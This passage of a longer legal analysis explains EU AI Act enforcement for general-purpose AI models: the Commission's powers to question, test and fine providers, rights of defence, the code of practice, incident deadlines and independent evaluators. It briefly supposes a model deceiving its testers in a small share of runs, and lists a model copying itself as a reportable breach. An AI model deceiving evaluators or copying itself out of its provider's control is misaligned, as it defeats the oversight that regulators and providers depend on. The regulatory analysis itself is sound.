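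- report serious incidents, and possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate.

Only the duty to report incidents requires providers to disclose information without being asked, so they can keep a worrying test result to themselves unless they have promised more under the code of practice. The Act doesn't specify how many days providers have to report an incident, but the Commission has issued a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

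### From a conversation to a withdrawal

The Commission's powers range from asking a provider questions to removing its model from the market. Suppose a provider reports in its technical file that its model failed every test of breaking into computer networks, and a security firm then publishes evidence that the model can break into them.

The AI Office would probably begin by talking to the provider. It has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since the duties began in August 2025. The European Commission calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice" on its web page about its AI Act enforcement powers. The Act also lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" before it requests information, access to a model or a change in conduct. Before requesting access, it can use this dialogue to ask about the provider's internal tests and safeguards. The AI Office may skip these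 dialogues even if a provider asks for one.

If talking to the provider does not settle the matter, the Commission can send a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. It may demand the documents that the Act requires the provider to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

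In the example, the Commission could ask for the raw test logs and the number of attempts the model had. The number matters because "failed every test" could be true but almost uninformative if the model had only a few attempts. A model with a 2 percent chance of success on each attempt will fail five independent attempts in a row about 90 percent of the time (0.98^5 ≈ 0.90).

The Commission can then test the model under *Article 92*, after consulting the AI Board, a committee of representatives of the EU countries. It may use outside experts and may demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A July 2026 regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adds that this access can extend to the model's parameters.

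When the Commission is checking compliance, it may evaluate the model only if the information it has gathered is insufficient, but the Act does not require it to request information first when it is investigating a systemic risk. In the example, it could start testing the model's hacking skills before the company had answered a request for information. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers as designed to escalate in sequence, which is right for compliance checks but not for investigations of systemic risk.

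Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. It can request that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU.

The drafting is odd in two places. The Commission's power to demand compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 but omits Article 55, which contains the duties on safety testing and security. The Commission could fine a company that neglected those duties, but it would apparently have to evaluate the model before ordering a particular safeguard. The power to withdraw a model has no condition except that the step be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would surely expect strong reasons for a withdrawal.

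If a provider offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make the offer binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies often offer changes to avoid a formal finding against them.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act expressly requires the authority to respond to a serious incident involving a high-risk AI product, but leaves intervention to the Commission's discretion when the incident involves a model. The Commission could therefore lawfully take no action even if a provider reported a grave incident on time and in full.

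### Who can prompt the Commission to act

The AI Office can open an inquiry on its own initiative. Three groups outside the Commission have a formal way to prompt one.

National market surveillance authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers on their behalf, and the Future of Life Institute thinks ordinary people may also be able to reach the Commission through them. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act may complain to such an authority, which must take the complaint into account and could pass it on to the Commission. The institute concedes that the right to complain might cover only finished products, which would make this route much narrower.

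Companies that build products on another company's model can report breaches of Articles 53 to 55 through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened two days before the power to fine took effect. These companies see a model's faults early and hold documentation that outsiders lack. But they must identify themselves, and a small firm whose only product runs on one supplier's model may hesitate to accuse that supplier. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially, but the supplier might guess from a complaint's contents who sent it. Employees and others who work with a provider can use a separate, anonymous whistleblower tool.

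The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk (*Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A majority of all members, at least 31 of the 60 experts, must agree to the alert, under the rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute.

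The panel cannot question a company directly, but it can ask the Commission to send a request for information on its behalf. The panel has to substantiate the request, which may be hard when its experts have no information to start from.

*Regulating AI Agents* points out that the AI Act gives people harmed by a model no right to sue its provider, though other EU laws may allow a claim. The public also learns little about these models, so the authorities are responsible for almost all enforcement.

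### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds for a fine. A provider risks one if it intentionally or negligently:

- infringes "the relevant provisions" of the Act;
- ignores a request for information, or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- refuses a measure that the Commission has requested;
- denies the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

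All four have the same ceiling, which is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but the article contains no such figures. The two parts of the ceiling meet where 3 percent of turnover equals €15 million:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

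Alphabet, Google's parent company, is far above that threshold. Christoph puts 3 percent of its turnover at more than €9 billion. Mistral was probably below the threshold in 2025. If its turnover that year was €200 million, 3 percent would be only €6 million, so the maximum fine would be €15 million, or 7.5 percent of turnover. Small companies can therefore face a larger maximum fine relative to turnover than Alphabet does. For fines on AI products, the Act caps small firms' fines at the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 has no such rule.

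In *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, the law firm Freshfields interprets the maximum fine as a share of the whole group's turnover. For an AI laboratory with €100 million in sales inside a group with €50 billion, that interpretation raises the maximum from €15 million to €1.5 billion.

These fines are maximums, and the Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate. It must also take into account any binding commitments the provider made in a structured dialogue. Before deciding, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. On appeal, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

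### Whether a failure to cooperate is enough

Article 101 lists specific refusals for which the Commission can fine a provider, but it does not mention the duty in Article 53(3) to "cooperate as necessary". No court has decided whether the Commission can fine a company for breaching that duty alone.

The argument for fining providers that fail to cooperate rests on the phrase "the relevant provisions". The Future of Life Institute finds it highly plausible that these include the procedural duties in Articles 52, 53(3) and 54 as well as the duties on documentation and safety. The Act's preamble supports this reading. In the passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, the lawmakers state that obligations on providers of these models should be enforceable by fines, and they make no exception for cooperation. The Commission also states in its guidelines that it will enforce "all obligations"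 with fines from August 2026.

The counter-argument is that a company must be able to tell in advance what the law punishes. "Cooperate as necessary" sets no deadline and specifies no action. The grounds for fines that concern information and access, by contrast, depend on a formal request with a stated purpose, a time limit and a warning about fines. If the Commission could fine a company for a poor answer to an informal email, it could avoid these protections by never sending a formal request. If "the relevant provisions" already covered every failure to cooperate, the lawmakers would hardly have needed to list particular failures separately.

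The arguments about the list and the vague wording are weaker than the one about avoiding protections. Lawmakers often list examples to remove doubt, and a ground for fining companies that refuse access to a model is useful even if it overlaps with a broader one. Vague wording does not necessarily invalidate the duty either. Courts have upheld very large fines for "abuse" of a dominant position under EU competition law, because they accept broad terms if a company could foresee, with good legal advice, how they would apply.

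Whether a provider could argue that it did not foresee a breach of Article 53(3) would depend largely on what it had done. Suppose an AI Office official asks a provider in writing to preserve the raw logs of a safety test because a formal request will follow within days. The provider deletes them that night, and when the request arrives, it truthfully answers that they no longer exist. It had no duty to keep raw logs in its technical file, and it has arguably neither ignored a formal request nor supplied false information, so Article 53(3) may be the only provision it has broken. But it knew exactly what the official wanted and why, so it could hardly claim that the law had taken it by surprise. A provider that was only slow to return telephone calls could make that claim much more credibly.

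The Act is more explicit about preserving evidence for high-risk AI products. After a serious incident, the provider must cooperate with the investigation and must inform the authorities before altering the product in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*. The Act has no matching sentence for general-purpose AI models. A defence lawyer would argue that lawmakers left it out deliberately, since they had written such a rule for high-risk products.

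The Commission can usually avoid a dispute over what "as necessary" means in Article 53(3). Article 93 covers compliance with Article 53, so the Commission can use it to turn the general duty to cooperate into a specific request, such as to preserve certain logs or to provide an engineer who can explain them. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it for ignoring a requested measure. Article 53(3) alone would matter mostly when a company acts before the Commission has had time to write such a request.

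Under the guidelines, a provider can use the code of practice to show that it meets its duties on documentation, copyright and systemic risk in Articles 53(1) and 55(1). This does not extend to the duty to cooperate in Article 53(3), so signing the code does not settle what cooperation requires.

### Older powers to demand answers

The Commission has sent companies compulsory questions for decades under competition law, and more recently under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Both give it evidence-gathering powers that it does not have under the AI Act's rules for models.

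| | AI Act, rules for models | Competition law | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the Commission can question | The model's provider | Any company or trade association | Very large platforms and search engines, and other businesses likely to know about the suspected breach |
| Whether a company must answer | Yes | Only if the Commission adopts a formal decision | Only if the Commission adopts a formal decision |
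| Highest fine for a misleading answer | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover | 1% of turnover |
| Highest penalty for each day of delay | No rate set | 5% of average daily turnover | 5% of average daily turnover |
| Inspection of offices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Highest fine for the main breach | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 10% of turnover | 6% of turnover |

The AI Act thus has the harshest penalties of the three for misleading answers and the mildest for the underlying offence. Fines for false information in other fields can still be substantial. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million under the merger rules, which also have a 1 percent ceiling. During the Commission's 2014 review of the WhatsApp takeover, Facebook had said that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. The Commission found that Facebook staff had known otherwise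 at the time.

The first row may show the most serious gap for a safety regulator. Article 91 lets the Commission question only the provider. If the Commission doubts a provider's account of a test, it cannot use that article to compel answers from the outside firm that ran the test, the cloud company that hosted it, or a rival that received a warning about the same flaw. These companies may choose to help, but a contract may require them to keep the information confidential. Officials also cannot arrive unannounced and copy files, as they can in a cartel case. They can test the model itself, which partly makes up for these limits, but they cannot learn from a test what managers knew at a given time.

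The Act also lacks daily penalties. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount of a fine, but it neither grants a power to impose one nor sets a rate. A company that delays its answer therefore faces a single fine at the end rather than a penalty that grows each day.

Competition cases also show how precise a request must be. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision requiring a cement maker to answer a very long questionnaire, because it described the suspected offence too vaguely for the company to judge whether the questions were necessary. Article 91 likewise requires a statement of purpose. A request for thousands of documents would probably need a more specific purpose than "to assess compliance with the AI Act".

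Christoph considers the Digital Services Act the closest precedent for how the Commission will behave. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the platform duties taking effect in August 2023, and then against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but imposed no fines in these cases during the first year. It issued its first fine under that law, €120 million against X, in December 2025. Christoph adds that the platform team had more staff and years of experience in competition cases, whereas the AI Office's unit for models with systemic risk is small.

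### Secrets and the right to a hearing

Companies will hand over more information if they trust the recipient to protect it. Articles 53 and 55 refer to Article 78, which obliges the Commission, national authorities and anyone who works for them to protect trade secrets, source code and information that bears on public security. Authorities may demand only data that is strictly necessary for their work. They must secure it against intruders and delete it when they no longer need it.

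This protection addresses one of the companies' better reasons for secrecy under the voluntary promises. A provider can give the AI Office prompts that are too dangerous to publish, and officials there must by law keep them confidential. But the public may never learn what the regulator knows. Article 78 still allows authorities to exchange information and issue warnings, and it lets the Commission share confidential material with regulators in other countries that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. It is doubtful whether a testing institute with no regulatory powers would count as a regulator.

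Article 94 gives providers procedural rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces its single sentence, which applies Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, a law written for goods such as toys and machinery. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the company how to challenge it, and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply before acting. In an emergency it may act at once and hear the company afterwards, so the Commission could restrict a model that was helping attackers shut down hospitals without waiting for a reply.

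### Answers a company may refuse to give

A company under investigation by the Commission has a much narrower right to silence than a suspect in a criminal case. The Court of Justice defined that right in *Orkem* (1989). The Commission suspected plastics producers of fixing prices and had ordered one of them, the French firm Orkem, to answer questions. The Court held that a company must supply facts and existing documents, even if they help to prove its guilt. But the Commission may not force it to give answers that amount to admitting the offence, because the Commission has to prove the offence itself. The Court upheld questions about meetings between the producers and struck down questions that would have made Orkem confess to joining a price-fixing scheme.

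No court has yet applied *Orkem* to the AI Act, but the judgment rests on general rights of defence, so it very likely applies there too. The Commission could then require a provider to state how much computing power it used, when its engineers first noticed an intrusion, and who received their report. It could also demand the emails in which the engineers discussed the intrusion. But it could not require an answer to "Why did you fail to report this serious incident without undue delay?", since any direct answer would concede the breach.

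Many useful questions fall between these examples. "Did you consider the event a serious incident?" is a question about what the staff believed at the time, which is a fact, but a "yes" would be strong evidence that a company which never reported the event broke the law. A provider's lawyers would probably hand over the documents instead of characterising the event. The Commission would lose little, because the documents are usually better evidence than an explanation written by counsel two months later.

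Individuals have a stronger right to silence than companies. In *DB v Consob* (2021), Italy's financial regulator had fined a man for insider dealing and another €50,000 for refusing to answer its questions. The Court of Justice held that a person may stay silent when their answers could expose them to criminal liability or to a penalty severe enough to count as criminal. The right covers plain facts as well as confessions, but it does not excuse obstruction such as refusing to attend a hearing or stalling.

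The Court expressly distinguished DB's position from that of companies under *Orkem*. Fines under Article 101 apply to providers, not their employees, so an engineer at a large AI company could rarely invoke the broader right in an AI Act case unless the answers might also support a prosecution under another law. But an individual who releases a model under their own name is personally the provider and might be able to claim that right.

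Legal advice has separate protection. In competition cases, the Commission may not demand a company's correspondence with independent lawyers about its defence, but EU courts have limited this protection to lawyers qualified in Europe and excluded in-house lawyers. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, an American developer could have to hand over a memo from its in-house counsel in San Francisco on whether an incident was reportable, but could withhold the same memo from an outside lawyer in Brussels.

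## The EU code of practice and the year without fines, August 2025 to August 2026

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but it sets few formats or deadlines. The EU's code of practice adds formats and deadlines for the companies that sign it. Signatories also promise to send the AI Office test results without being asked, which the general duty to cooperate probably does not require.

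### What a signature changes

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, all three came out on 10 July 2025. The law firm Steptoe says the Commission and the AI Board formally endorsed them on 1 August, one day before the duties began.

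Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory can offer it as evidence of compliance with the Act, but unlike a formal technical standard, the code creates no presumption of compliance. The Commission may still find that a company followed every measure in the code and broke the Act.

Signatories gain lighter supervision. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission promised to "focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence" to the code. A company that hasn't signed must explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code's measures, so the code is likely to be the standard even for companies that reject it. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about what they do.

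Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. That overstates the pressure, because the Commission cannot fine a company for declining. But declining does make more work for a company's lawyers and engineers, since the Commission has a fair reason to ask more questions of companies it knows less about.

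### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere. The others are Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo and Pleias. An older version of the list had 28 names, but eight little-known firms have since disappeared from it and one has joined. These changes hardly affect systemic risk, because most signatories are too small to owe the heavier duties. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would owe them.

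Elon Musk's AI company, which the Commission lists as xAI, signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. In July 2025 it said that it supported the safety chapter but considered other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions an overreach.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Meta considered the code a brake on innovation and thought Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, also objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The claim that it goes beyond the Act has some basis, since the code sets deadlines in days for reporting an incident and the Act does not. But a company that doesn't sign still has to report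 "without undue delay", and it has to guess what the Commission will accept as prompt.

Neither company has changed its position on the code. But both signed a voluntary White House agreement in September 2026 that centres on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list, and neither is Zhipu, the Chinese company that accepted the Seoul commitments in 2024. They have the same legal duties as any other provider if they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

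### The framework and the model report

Nine independent experts, including Samwald and Bengio, wrote the chapter on systemic risk, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). It contains ten commitments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full.

A signatory begins by writing a safety framework, a more demanding version of the document the Seoul signatories promised to publish. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. For cyber risk, one tier might be the ability to find known flaws in small programs, and the next might be the ability to break into a defended company network without help. The company describes the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when it will have a model above the highest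 tier reached so far, so the AI Office learns when the company expects its models to become more dangerous.

If a model's risks are unacceptable by the company's own criteria, the company promises not to develop, release or use the model until it has reduced those risks. The criteria must include a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate the model and safeguards that fail.

The model report applies the framework to a particular model. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and states the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company also provides all test results that bear on the risks, compares the model with and without its safeguards, and outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. The AI Office therefore receives test results that the company could have withheld under the Act alone. The commitment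 to report does not cover a model that the company never places on the market, although the framework applies to that model's development.

Raw evidence must accompany the results. From each relevant test, the company supplies at least five random samples of what testers put in and what the model produced. Five samples are enough to show an official what a test looks like but reveal little about rare behaviour. If a model deceives its testers in 1 percent of runs, the chance that at least one of five random samples shows this is only about 5 percent:

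1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.05

The AI Office would need about 300 samples to have a 95 percent chance. It can ask for a "sufficiently large number", and the company must include any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk. But officials have to suspect something before they ask, and the company decides which runs are informative.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. That exception could matter for American companies if their government classifies the results of tests on weapons.

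### When each document is due

The company must submit the report by the time it places the model on the market. It does not have to wait for a reply, so it can lawfully send the report on the morning of the launch. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report may follow up to 15 business days later, which would be 28 September for a model launched on 7 September 2026. Until then, officials would have an interim version with the company's reasons for proceeding and any developments that change the wider risks, but without the full test results. The code therefore gives the AI Office much better information than the Act does, but companies still do not need the office's approval to launch.

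| What the signatory does | Deadline in the chapter |
|---|---|
| Approves its safety framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before release |
| Gives the AI Office the framework, or an update | Within five business days of approving it |
| Reassesses the framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there are grounds for doubt |
| Gives the AI Office the model report | By the time of release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
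| Updates the report after deliberately changing a model | Before the changed model reaches the market |
| Updates the report for other reasons | Within "a reasonable amount of time" |
| Updates the report on its most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| Gives the AI Office an updated report | Within five business days of approving it, with the same possible delay of up to 15 business days |
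| Reports serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Reports a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of the model | Within 5 days |
| Reports a death | Within 10 days |
| Reports serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | Within 15 days |
| Sends further reports on an unresolved incident | At least every four weeks |
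| Sends the final incident report | Within 60 days of resolving the incident |

Several of these deadlines start when the company approves a document. If outside researchers publish a new way around a model's safeguards, a signatory has a "reasonable" time to revise its report, and the five business days begin only after its managers approve the revision. A slow company could take weeks without missing a fixed deadline. The six-month rule limits the delay for the most capable models, but it does not apply if the model has not changed since the last report, or if the company will release a more capable one within a month.

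### Incident reports and near misses

The deadlines for reporting incidents run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If attackers use a model to permanently disable a power station on 1 June, and the company finds the evidence in its logs on 20 June, its first report is due on 22 June. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the damage is enough to require a report. A company that never looked for incidents would never face a deadline, so the chapter requires signatories to review sources such as police and media reports, social media and research papers. It also allows late reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

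The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response, while the root cause analysis can come later. This order makes sense because a regulator may have to warn hospitals or banks, and engineers often need weeks to work out why a model behaved as it did. The signatories' recitals add that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

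The Act's reporting duty mostly leaves out near misses, and the code does not require a company to report a near miss on its own. But if a near miss undermines the case for the model's safety, the company must revise its model report and send the revision to the AI Office. When a serious incident occurs, the company must also report any pattern of connected near misses that its monitoring has found.

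### What outside evaluators can see

Before release, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model alongside its own staff, with two exceptions. The first is for a model at least as safe as a "safe reference model". To qualify, the new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from trivial increases. Models on the market before July 2025 can serve as references even though nobody assessed them under the code. This exception is of little use for a company's newest and strongest model, because its scores are likely to be higher.

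The second exception applies if a company cannot find a suitable evaluator. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The think tank interface had asked for almost the same rule, with outside assessment by default and an exemption only after a four-week search. The code gives 20 days only as an example, so a company might be able to justify a shorter search.

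Evaluators must get adequate time, computing power and technical access. Where appropriate, this includes access to a version of the model without its usual safeguards. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests. A company that offered only three days before a launch would struggle to show that this was adequate, though the wording does not rule it out.

After release, the company must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where that exists, and its least restricted version. The company must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It may not train its models on their tests without permission or retaliate against them for publishing their findings, as long as they follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. It normally cannot delay publication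 by more than 30 business days. Under the 2023 and 2024 promises, companies could refuse such evaluators access.

### The recital on cooperation and the measures behind it

The chapter opens with recitals, in which the signatories "recognise" certain principles. Only the commitments that follow set out what signatories "will" do. The recital on cooperation covers developers, downstream businesses, researchers, civil society and regulators, and it describes much more collaboration than the commitments do.

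| Cooperation in the recital | What a signatory must do | What the chapter only encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods and infrastructure | Nothing towards other developers | All such sharing |
| Agreements to share information about risks | Take account of relevant information it receives from the AI Office, the scientific panel or bodies the office endorses | Entering into any agreement |
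| Work with academia and civil society | Give independent evaluators access | Joint research, interviews, surveys and community testing |
| Work with companies that build on or modify the model | Tell them about any direct channels for reporting incidents | Wider cooperation in assessing risks |
| Cooperation with the AI Office | Deliver the reports above and supply further records on request | Collaboration with other providers and researchers that goes beyond this |

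A signatory could meet every commitment without telling a rival about a flaw that affects both their models. It could also satisfy the parts about civil society by studying literature and monitoring its own users, because the chapter presents surveys, interviews and joint research as examples a company may choose from. The recital may help the Commission interpret an unclear commitment, but it cannot add one that the drafters left out. The drafters had some reason for caution, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals and the recital limits sharing to what EU law permits.

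The public also gets less information than the AI Office. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive passages. A university group comparing two companies' tests may have to work from those summaries.

### How the first year worked

Although the Commission could not yet fine anyone, it could already decide which models carried systemic risk. Companies that were training or planning such a model on 2 August 2025, for later release, had until 16 August to notify the Commission.

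The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) only on 18 July, which gave companies about two weeks to read its interpretation of their duties before those duties applied. To allow for this, the Commission asked companies that expected difficulties to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply, and promised particular consideration for those launching their first model with systemic risk. It also encouraged close informal contact during training, so that problems would surface before they could delay a release.

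The European Commission also promised in its *General FAQ* not to treat signatories as having broken the code if they did not carry out every commitment immediately. It would assume good faith and help them catch up. The signatories and the AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the office chairs, to apply the code consistently.

In practice, supervision consisted largely of the technical compliance dialogues described earlier. The European Commission says that these were meant to improve how providers assess and reduce risks, and that most of the relevant providers had signed the code and were implementing it. It gives no example of a safeguard that a company strengthened as a result. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, found the approach "very cooperative" (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).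 This is first-hand evidence about tone, but it comes from the companies' side, and cooperative discussions may or may not lead to better safeguards.

On 4 November 2025 the Commission issued a form for reporting serious incidents, with fields that match the code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Companies outside the code can also use the form to show compliance with the Act itself. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by lawyers at act legal, notes that the form has no field to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final, even though companies report in stages. Such a field would be easy to add and would help officials who receive several reports on one incident identify the last one.

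The other piece of work concerned who counts as an independent evaluator. Under the code, an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. But many evaluators earn their living from contracts with AI developers, and the code does not specify how much income from one client amounts to dependence. A firm that gets 80 percent of its revenue from OpenAI may hesitate to publish an unwelcome result about an OpenAI model, even if its contract guarantees it complete freedom, whereas one that gets 5 percent has less to lose by publishing.

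In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited specialists to discuss what makes an external evaluator of general-purpose AI models qualified and independent. On 15 July the AI Office presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The participants broadly welcomed the system but asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. The office published its answers on 21 October and described them as its current views, which may change.

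The AI Office first showed how it might judge evaluators' independence 18 days before fines became possible, almost a year after signatories had promised independent testing. A company that chose its evaluators in good faith during 2025 would have a decent defence if the office later rated them poorly. Under the guidelines, enforcement was to take account of how new the evaluators' profession was.

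### The case for starting softly

The Commission calls its approach "collaborative, staged, and proportionate". The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite made the classic argument for such an approach in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator works mostly at the base, where it persuades and advises. If a company does not respond, the regulator moves up to warnings, then to penalties, and finally to closing the business. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

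Ayres and Braithwaite argued that companies obey for different reasons. Some managers want to do the right thing, and an inspector who treats them as criminals teaches them to hide problems and dispute every rule. Others respond only to cost, and they will exploit a regulator who only persuades. Since a regulator can't tell in advance which kind of company it faces, it should begin with cooperation and then respond to how the company behaves. Starting gently is safer when the regulator can eventually impose severe penalties, because the company knows what will follow if it refuses to cooperate.

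The authors drew on earlier work by the political scientist John Scholz, who treated inspections as a repeated game. A simplified version shows when a soft start should work. Suppose that a company can gain *G* by evading a duty once. If the regulator notices, which happens with probability *p*, it supervises the company strictly from then on, at a cost to the company of *L* a year. The company values next year's money at a fraction *d* of this year's. Evasion does not pay if:

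G ≤ p × L × d ÷ (1 − d)

With *d* at 0.9, the last part of the formula equals 9. If strict supervision costs a company €2 million a year and the regulator always notices skipped tests, the threat of supervision is worth €18 million, enough to deter a company that would save €10 million by skipping them. If the regulator notices only half the time, the threat is worth €9 million and the company skips the tests. Deterrence therefore depends on the regulator's chance of finding out. Model reports and outside evaluators raise that chance, which is the best reason to regard the code as part of enforcement rather than a substitute for it.

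The EU could not fine providers of general-purpose AI during the first year, but they knew that fines could begin in August 2026. Under the guidelines, fines were meant for companies "not fully compliant on that date", so a company could probably neglect a duty in autumn 2025, fix the problem by July 2026 and avoid a fine. Managers still had a reason to prepare early, because frameworks and testing teams take months to build.

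Persuasion suits ordinary failings better than sudden disasters. A regulator can ask a company twice to fix poor documentation and lose only time, but if a model is helping someone release a pathogen, an initial round of talks may use up the only days in which anyone could act. From August 2026 the Commission could skip its dialogues in such a case. Before then, however serious the danger, it had no power under these rules to order a model off the market.

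### Whether companies wrote their own test

A soft approach is more worrying if the regulated companies also shaped the rules, because it may be a sign of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. The AI companies took part in drafting the code alongside hundreds of other participants. The lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in 2025 that model providers had dedicated workshops with the drafters while others had much more limited access.

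The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), issued that March, contained 16 commitments on systemic risk, but the final text has ten. This is weak evidence of dilution, since drafters can merge commitments without weakening them. The wording of the final chapter gives critics a stronger argument. Companies define their own risk tiers, judge whether they have reached them and select their own evaluators. The glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as best, so an industry with uniformly poor habits could meet it. The drafters partly addressed this problem by requiring the "state of the art" for most important tasks, which they defined as going beyond best practice.

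Participants other than AI developers also had something to gain. In *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, HackerOne welcomes the final code for reflecting many of its suggestions, which included bug bounties, or payments to outsiders who find security flaws. HackerOne sells bug-bounty services, so the official text includes a proposal from an interested party, though the advice may be sound and bounties are common in software.

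Defenders of the code can reply that independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, and that the Commission and the AI Board had to approve the result. Regulators also need the companies' knowledge, because an official who has never trained a large model will struggle to say which tests are feasible or how long they take. Some of the code's terms are plainly inconvenient for companies, such as unredacted reports, free access for outside testers and the ban on retaliation. Because the code gives no presumption of conformity, the Commission can enforce the Act directly if a measure in the code proves too weak.

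This last reply is legally sound but may be less convincing in practice. The Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories follow the code, so it will look less often for dangers that the code missed. The Future of Life Institute sensibly concludes that complaints from downstream companies and alerts from the scientific panel matter more when the Commission trusts signatories more.

Ayres and Braithwaite also worried about capture, and they proposed a remedy called tripartism. A public-interest group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with a company, and have the same right to sue the company. The EU system has only parts of this. Outside evaluators may test a model, but no consumer or safety group has a right to read the unredacted model report or join the compliance dialogues. A serious objection to granting these rights is that the reports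 may describe how to make a model produce weapons advice. A few vetted experts bound to secrecy, such as members of the scientific panel, could fill part of the public-interest group's role.

The quality of supervision also depends on staff. When the code came out, its chairs and vice-chairs issued a statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, urging the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to review the chapter regularly, for instance every two years. They praised the staff they had worked with but found them too few and too busy with urgent deadlines to follow developments at the frontier. Officials in that position will often have to accept a company's account of its own tests, even if the code makes the company document them thoroughly.

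## Binding duties outside the European Union, 2023 to 2026

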